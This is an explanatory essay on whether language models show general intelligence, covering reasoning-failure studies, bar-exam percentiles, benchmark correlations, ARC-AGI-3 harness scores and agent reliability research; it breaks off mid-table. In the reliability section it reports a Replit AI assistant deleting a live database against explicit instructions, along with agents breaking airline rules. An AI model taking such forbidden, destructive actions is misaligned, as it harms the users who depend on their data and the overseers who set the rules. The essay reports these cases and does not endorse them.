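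The largest drops came when they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. For example, a question about how many apples there are might mention that five of them are small. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and the models still struggled when the prompt included several worked examples of the same question. Because the failure persisted despite a serious attempt to elicit the right answer, it is better evidence of a real weakness than the dead cow example. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Another possible explanation is that the models assume every number in a word problem is there to be used, as schoolchildren also tend to do.

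*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews tests of whether models can work out what another person believes, including false beliefs. GPT-3 mostly failed these tests. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solve many of the standard versions, but small changes to the questions can still make them fail. Both models date from 2024, so these results don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

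### The Illusion of Thinking

The competition papers were a side issue for Shojaee and colleagues. For their main experiment, published in June 2025, they used four puzzles that a tester can make harder without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move $n$ discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** make $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers change places along a row with one empty space. This takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
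- **River Crossing:** ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. It analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size of puzzle. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored almost nothing. Near that point the reasoning models also began writing fewer steps, although most were well below their length limits. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

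Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the scoring program had marked every attempt at those sizes as a failure. That is a serious mistake, but it doesn't affect the smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen fewer of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rarer on the web. If so, some of the success on Tower of Hanoi may have come from familiarity.

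Lawsen also argued that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit allows the 4,095 moves needed for twelve discs but not the 8,191 needed for thirteen. But most of the models collapsed before nine discs, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, quoting one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not illegal moves.

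He then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with fifteen discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the method, perhaps from memory, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But Shojaee and colleagues had already given their models the method, and the models still failed to carry it out move by move. A 1% risk of error on each move would by itself reduce the success rate with eight discs to about 8%, but it would not explain why Claude made its first error sooner with twelve discs than with ten.

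Together, the two experiments suggest that the models of early 2025 could write a program to solve the puzzle but could not reliably write out a long solution themselves. This limitation hardly matters to a user who can run the program, but it matters more for tasks that no short program can do.

### Failures that persist

Song and colleagues at Caltech, Stanford and Carleton College collected language model failures from hundreds of studies. They call a failure fundamental if it comes from the way the models are built and affects many tasks. Counting is one example, and even reasoning models have trouble with it. One suspected cause is that a model receives text as tokens instead of single letters. Models also fail to combine two facts they can use separately.

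Models are also weak at multiplying large numbers. They often get the first digit of a product right and the last digit wrong, although the last digit is much easier. To find the last digit of 4,817 × 6,239, a person needs only 7 × 9. This pattern suggests that the models estimate the size of the answer instead of following the method taught in school. Developers can avoid the problem by giving a model a calculator, and Song and colleagues say that reliance on such tools increasingly overshadows research on arithmetic itself.

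The best-understood example is the "reversal curse". A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". GPT-style models learn to predict text in one direction. BERT, an older model that learned from the words on both sides of a gap, does not have this fault. Some researchers argue that scale alone will not remove it, because most facts appear too rarely in the training text to be stated in both orders. Marcus's forecast needed an argument of this kind, with a known cause for a fault and a reason to expect the fault to persist. But the reversal curse gives little support to his case for a hybrid of networks and symbols, because it comes from the direction of training and adding reversed sentences to the training text helps.

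Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, welcomed the review as evidence that close to a trillion dollars had not solved the problem. He disclosed that Goodman, who co-wrote it, had worked with him at Geometric Intelligence. The review shows that the failures are varied and that some have deep causes, but because it collects only failures, it cannot show whether they are becoming rarer. It also describes o1 and o3-mini, models from late 2024 and early 2025, as state of the art.

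### How much an answer should count

A wrong answer multiplies the odds that a model lacks an ability by

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{lacks it})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{has it})}$$

The numerator cannot exceed 1. The denominator depends on how the tester asks, and the MultiArith results give a rough idea of its size. We can treat the 2022 version of GPT-3 as having the ability, though this is a simplification because ability comes in degrees. It got 82.3% of the bare questions wrong, so one wrong answer under those conditions raises the odds that a system lacks the ability by a factor of at most 1.2. The maximum factor is 4.7 when the prompt includes "Let's think step by step" and 14 when it includes eight fully worked examples.

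A single failure refutes the claim that a system never makes a certain mistake, but it is weak evidence that the system lacks an ability. A failure rate on questions chosen in advance estimates how often people who use the system in the same way will see it fail. The 17.7% matters to a company whose customers type bare questions, but a researcher who wants to know what the model can do should look at the 93%. If a failure persists despite rewording, worked examples, repeated attempts and the chance to write out the steps, it is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, just as Nim's failure was good evidence about chimpanzees. Extending that conclusion to later models requires a further reason, such as a cause that more data and parameters would not remove.

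How much a right answer shows depends on how likely a model without the ability would be to give it. A correct reply to a yes-or-no question at most doubles the odds that the model has the ability, because a guess is right half the time. A correct reply to a famous prompt may barely change the odds, because the model may have memorized it. Solving an unpublished problem with a long numerical answer is much stronger evidence, because the model is unlikely to have guessed or memorized the answer.

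## Does human-level skill at one task imply it at others?

A correct solution to an unpublished problem is good evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind. The same solution from a person would be evidence of other abilities too. Someone who passes a law exam can presumably also read a lease, write a polite letter and remember what a client said yesterday, though the exam tests none of these. Exams are useful because such inferences about people are usually correct.

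Inferences from one skill to another hold for people because human abilities tend to be correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of $r$ and both follow a bell curve. Someone who is $z$ standard deviations above average at one will, on average, be $rz$ standard deviations above average at the other. If $r$ is 0.5, a person at the 90th percentile on one test ($z \approx 1.28$) has an expected score at about the 74th percentile on the other.

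Sceptics argue that the correlation between skill at one task and skill at others was measured in people. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any accountant but can't do the rest of an accountant's job. Language models also acquire their skills differently from people, so a human-level score on one task is not enough to show human-level skill at others.

This argument is awkward for Marcus, because if a model's abilities aren't linked the way a person's are, its failure at one task doesn't imply failure at others. A person who thought that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies probably couldn't write software, but a model that makes this mistake might be able to.

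### Chess, toddlers and frisbees

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over many millions of years, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. So how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. This is why Hofstadter was wrong to expect general intelligence from a program that could beat grandmasters.

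Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, described the mistake in a 2017 essay. If a person says a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. An image-captioning program of the time could produce the same caption without being able to answer either question. Brooks called the caption a performance and the wider ability we infer from it a competence, a word Firestone uses more narrowly. Any current chatbot can answer the frisbee questions, but people can make the same mistake about newer systems.

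### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why chess skill means different things in people and machines. A person who plays well had to learn the game, and can use the same ability to learn other things. A chess program may owe its strength to knowledge its programmers built in, or to more practice games than a person could play in many lifetimes. With enough of either, Chollet argued, a developer can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task without making it any better at new ones.

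He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is an average over a wide range of tasks:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average of}\;\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant training it receives. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from anything in that training. If two players without relevant priors reach the same strength, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, the first scores a thousand times higher on that task.

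The definition also provides an answer to the common complaint that critics such as Marcus stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine masters it. Chollet thinks they are often right to do so, because the intelligence that produced a chess program belonged to the programmers. But a critic could use this argument to dismiss any machine's success without risk of being proved wrong. Chollet took that risk by publishing a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

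*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. For many purposes, that everyday notion hardly matters. Chollet himself says that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when the task is all anyone wants from the system. A hospital that only wants a program to read X-rays doesn't have to care how many X-rays the program learned from, but it should care if it also plans to have the program talk to patients.

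### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* stated that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, and that GPT-3.5 had scored 213. It put the scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles, respectively. GPT-4's result seemed to place it among good law graduates.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no official percentiles for the exam and no explanation in OpenAI's report of where the 90th-percentile figure came from. That figure roughly matches an unofficial chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, using a July chart for one and estimated bell curves for the others.

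| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is lower because it excludes people who failed. Suppose 31 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it beats 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%.) The estimates depend on the assumed bell curves. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded the essays.

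GPT-4 passed the bar exam whichever group it is compared with, while GPT-3.5 had done badly. Its marks on other writing tests help to show what that result implied about its other abilities. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was at about the 54th percentile in the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and between the 8th and 22nd in an advanced school exam on English literature. Half of the bar exam consists of essays, so a person who scored in its top tenth would rarely do so badly on these tests. If GPT-4's bar essays were really near the 45th percentile, the contrast is much smaller. Martínez's correction therefore makes GPT-4 look less impressive but more consistent in its writing across exams.

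He doubted that the exam is a good measure of even a human lawyer's competence, since practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. It is a worse measure for a model, because human candidates must sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had in effect absorbed the books in training. Examiners can also assume that a law graduate is able to learn a client's name and remember it the next week, but a later study of GPT-4's memory found that it could not.

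### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, showed the harm this unevenness can do and made "jagged" a common word for it. In their field experiment, 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. About half of them worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing a new kind of shoe and planning its launch. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

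The other consultants advised a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, but a careful consultant who read the notes could get it right. About 84% of the consultants working without GPT-4 got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those who used it.

Both kinds of work looked like ordinary consulting to the consultants, and nothing about the brand problem suggested that GPT-4 could not handle it. Many accepted a persuasive wrong answer to a question they would have got right on their own. This shows that even skilled users could not reliably tell which tasks GPT-4 could do. Because the result comes from a single problem chosen for its difficulty, it does not show how much of a consultant's work was beyond GPT-4, and that share has surely changed since 2023.

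### Good models are good at most things

Advocates of scaling can reply that abilities do go together in language models, much as they do in people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and other skills. They then looked for a few numbers per model that would reproduce all its scores:

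$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i \cdot S_m$$

Here $B_{i,m}$ is the result of model $m$ on test $i$, $S_m$ is a short list of numbers that describes the model, and $\gamma_i$ is how much each number matters for the test. One number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The first was close to an overall average, and the others reflected reasoning and programming. If the tests measured unrelated skills, describing a model would take nearly as many numbers as there are tests.

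Ruan and colleagues also used this structure and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. The prediction was accurate, so a language model's scores on simple tests do carry information about its other abilities.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this regularity in its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles the way psychologists score exams whose candidates answer different questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

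$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit is good across 39 benchmarks. In a separate analysis of rankings, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two tests of mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

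Comparing models from different years inflates these correlations. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size goes with vocabulary because both grow with age, but among ten-year-olds the two are almost unrelated. A model from 2025 likewise beats GPT-2 at practically everything. Epoch AI warns of this and notes that rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study of language models found three and another found one. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests varied enough to settle such questions for people, and AI may need different tests.

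### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it for one purpose improves it for all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately.

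The common factor explained only about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in the rest. The largest remaining pattern combined strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the models that fitted it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. As Epoch AI says, this is weak evidence, because the pattern is barely distinguishable from noise.

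The distinction matters because Marcus has always said that networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them. In a contingent world, he could be right and the models could still become good at nearly everything, as long as developers kept adding examples. But each improvement would cost money, and success at one task would be no reason to expect success at tasks the models hadn't been trained on.

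### Strong correlations and an inhuman profile

Even a perfect correlation among models would not show that they have a human mix of abilities. Imagine two tests, one of university science and one of simple visual puzzles, with these invented scores:

| | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 15 |
| Model C | 80 | 25 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 95 |

The three models lie exactly on a line, so anyone who knows a model's science score can predict its puzzle score. The adult is far from that line. A model that equalled her at science would score 10 on the puzzles, and one that did much better than her at science would still fail most of them. A correlation between models' scores depends only on how the models differ from one another, so subtracting five points from every model's puzzle score would leave it unchanged while widening the gap between models and people.

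METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In July 2025 it compared horizons across several fields. The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on tests of software and reasoning. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tests that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, although those horizons were growing at a similar rate.

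If both horizons doubled every four months, the ratio between them would stay constant, and a factor of 40 to 100 would keep computer use about 21 to 27 months behind. Computer use would reach the stronger skill's present level in about two years, but the stronger skill would have improved by the same factor in that time. It would then be fair to say both that the weakness was disappearing and that the profile was as uneven as ever.

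### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, compares models' abilities with a person's in the most detail. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and assesses GPT-4 and GPT-5 on tasks adapted from tests for people.

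| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. It could not, for instance, recall a story that a user had told it the day before. Among people, only those with severe amnesia have a profile like this. Neither model got any of the four points for avoiding hallucination, which are part of the score for memory retrieval.

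The rise from 27 to 57 shows rapid progress, and Marcus signed a paper that says so. But about 12 of the 30 extra points came from handling images and sound, which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 as unable to do at all. Another 13 came from on-the-spot reasoning and mathematics. Marcus had expected larger models to lack these abilities, though it is unclear from the scores whether they came from size or from other changes in training.

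The total depends on the choice to weight every ability equally. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system with 90% overall and 0% for long-term memory would still be badly impaired. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power.

Their treatment of workarounds is more debatable. Developers make up for the missing memory by putting long documents into the model's context, the text it can process at one time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" that mask a weakness and become expensive or fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. That is a good reason to withhold marks when testing the model itself, but an employer who wants to know whether the whole system can do a job should count the workarounds wherever they succeed.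 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the definition doesn't say whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

### Two tests of paid work

Models' results on tests made from real jobs also vary widely with the jobs included. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

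A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields including architecture, animation and video games. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

Unevenness explains part of this difference, because the freelance projects relied more on vision and specialised software. But they were also longer, averaging about 29 hours compared with about seven for GDPval tasks. If a 29-hour project were four seven-hour tasks, and an agent had an independent 48% chance of doing each one properly, it would complete the project about 5% of the time. The standards differ too, since graders may prefer a model's report to an expert's even if neither would satisfy a client. The 2.5% figure is for agents from 2025, so it is no guide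 to what GPT-6 Astra can do.

Astra's results on such work are mixed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked well below the position its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held. Rivals may have improved since then, so the lower rank does not prove that Astra does the work worse. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra had lost ground on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

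### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

Astra made its most striking gain on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The test consists of small games without instructions, so a player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

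The March result is one of the clearest examples of skill at one task not carrying over to another. Models that could already do advanced mathematics and write large programs scored almost zero on games that ordinary people work out for themselves. Six months later most of that gap had closed, which is equally clear evidence against treating the gap as permanent.

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models. The 99.9% comes from an adapter that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context. Live Science reports that Astra took about half as many actions per level as people did when using this adapter.

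Which score is fairer depends on the claim. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with Opus 5, because a tailored one may help some models more than others. The higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do, as it was when worked examples raised GPT-3's score on word problems. But managing context is the sort of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Astra's score fell by more than a third without the adapter, so a user who runs Astra in other software can't assume that it will learn as well there.

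A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not establish a general ability to learn either. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra's result meaningful progress but said that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most of what people have to learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests based on Chollet's definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. By Chollet's own reasoning, only success at learning across a broad range of tasks would demonstrate intelligence.

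### The exchange in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are already "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they used. The first level covers ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second requires expert achievements, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and doctoral-level work in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

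Chen and colleagues say that we also credit other people with general intelligence in this way, and on weaker evidence. That is true, but a century of research shows that people's tested abilities correlate with their untested ones. An olympiad medallist can remember what happened yesterday, whereas GPT-5 could not. The same evidence therefore supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a model.

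Chen and colleagues answer this objection well by arguing that many features of human cognition are inessential to general intelligence. We still consider a patient with amnesia generally intelligent, even though she can no longer hold most jobs. If they are right, a model without long-term memory is less useful but may still be generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the models tested in 2025 fail if the standard is a well-educated adult's whole cognitive profile. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which standard a model must meet to count as AGI.

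Marcus and two colleagues replied in Nature. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which benchmarks do not test well. It adds that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons, for example, can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, but nobody thinks they understand the pictures as humans do.

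Their best evidence is a study in which language models and people judged how reliable various news sources were. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. The difference in process matters because it affects what the models do in uncertain cases. But researchers found it by looking at behaviour, so the example is a better argument for wider testing than for looking beyond behaviour.

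Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise definitions of intelligence that rest on behaviour alone. This is hard to reconcile with *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus signed and which they cite with approval. Its tests are broader than an olympiad, but they are also tests of behaviour, so any system that performed every task on its list would score 100% and count as AGI, however it worked internally.

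In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci describes another letter to Nature, in which he objected to comparing minds and language models as if both were black boxes. He argued that our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, which we don't fully understand, whereas engineers designed the models to predict text. This is a good reason not to assume that correlations between skills measured in people also hold for language models. But it doesn't establish what the models are unable to do, since people who knew that GPT-3 predicted text still disagreed about what its successors would learn.

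### Are the weak spots filling in or moving?

Both sides agree that the weak spots exist. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI calling the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks yet unable to do some very basic ones. It also quotes examples from an October 2025 lecture by Marcus, such as models that could not label the parts of an elephant and drew five hands when he asked for three. He thinks the cause is structural and that new failures will keep appearing as developers fix the old ones.

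The best way to find out is to test models on a fixed list of tasks, because critics naturally stop mentioning failures that have gone away. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias in benchmarks, since those on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Someone who followed only the newest tests would keep seeing failures even if every old weakness had disappeared.

*A Definition of AGI* uses a fixed list of ten abilities, of which seven improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, three stayed the same and none got worse. Image models likewise came to handle all five scenes in Alexander's bet. So far, models seem to be filling in their gaps, though at very different speeds. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than its predecessor at customer support and long documents, and Davis and Marcus had found similar losses in the GPT-3 of 2022. People who rely on a model for one task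 can therefore be worse off after an upgrade, even if the new model is better on average.

The strongest models also still have uneven skills. According to OpenAI figures reported by Live Science, Astra scores 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office work that takes several steps in several applications. The two percentages are not on a common scale, and a fair comparison would need people to take both tests, but hardly any office worker could solve the mathematics problems.

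The future of the remaining weak spots depends partly on which of Epoch AI's two worlds is closer to reality. If one underlying ability determines performance on most tasks, further general progress should raise the low scores along with the high ones. If developers have to pay for each skill separately, the gaps will close first where customers spend the most and may stay open in tasks that matter to only a few people.

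## Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Models have gained many capabilities since January 2023, when Altman warned that their weaknesses show by the hundredth use. But most benchmarks run each task once and report the share of correct answers, which provides little evidence of whether repeated use still exposes such weaknesses.

*Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessments, running each one three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. Someone who tested them only once could therefore have ranked them among the best.

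### Four parts of reliability

In aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, engineers want to know how a system fails as well as how often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University derived four parts of reliability from these engineers' practice in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

| Part | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
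| Consistency | Whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task | It approves a refund on one run and refuses it on the next |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with new wording, a broken tool or a different data format | It understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail | It is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones |
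| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results | It deletes a company's database |

The last example is real. The coding company Replit had an AI assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

To measure consistency of results, Rabanser and colleagues run each of $T$ tasks several times and compute

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

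where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed. Suppose one agent always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest, while another completes every task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. The first is far easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to keep away from it. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so consistency is only worth having alongside accuracy.

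Predictability also needs more than one measure. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. For that, its confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which the researchers call discrimination.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser's team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random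 and asked the agents how confident they were.

Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

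Other parts of reliability did improve. Recent models were noticeably better at estimating their own accuracy. They also broke fewer of the airline's rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On τ-bench, an agent's confidence became a better guide to which results needed checking, but it did not improve in this way on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

The overall score stayed nearly flat partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues built it. Consistency of results makes up only a ninth of it. Another two ninths measure whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only wants a booking changed. Two more ninths measure resistance to broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum. The researchers sensibly left safety out of the score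 so that an average would not hide rare disasters, but this excluded one of the areas in which newer models had clearly improved.

The reliability score also excludes accuracy by design. An agent that goes from 60% to 90% accuracy fails a quarter as often, and its users will notice even if its reliability score doesn't change. Whether that improvement is enough depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, so results could differ for other kinds of work.

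### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

An earlier study of chatbots, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), reached a harsher conclusion. It tested 32 models from the GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text, with fifteen phrasings for each. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and asked people how hard they expected the questions to be.

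Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to phrasing. But they also avoided far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models improved mostly on hard questions and kept failing on easy ones. A model might add two fifty-digit numbers correctly and then fail to add 3,913 and 92. Users needed to check answers at almost every level of difficulty, but people who did check often accepted wrong answers as right.

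The paper's title overstates its results, since accuracy and stability both improved. Much of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than caution. Such text is also a failure, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Wrong answers became more plausible, which is the most important finding for users.

Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models with tools. In a later document, they collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples show that the faults persisted into late 2024, but not how common they still were.

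### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing, which would explain why models stopped avoiding questions. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and on the tenth that answer could score lower than one containing a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (They print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

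$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 0.75.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. Its expected results depend on whether it answers the 40 uncertain questions:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Blank | Usual score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
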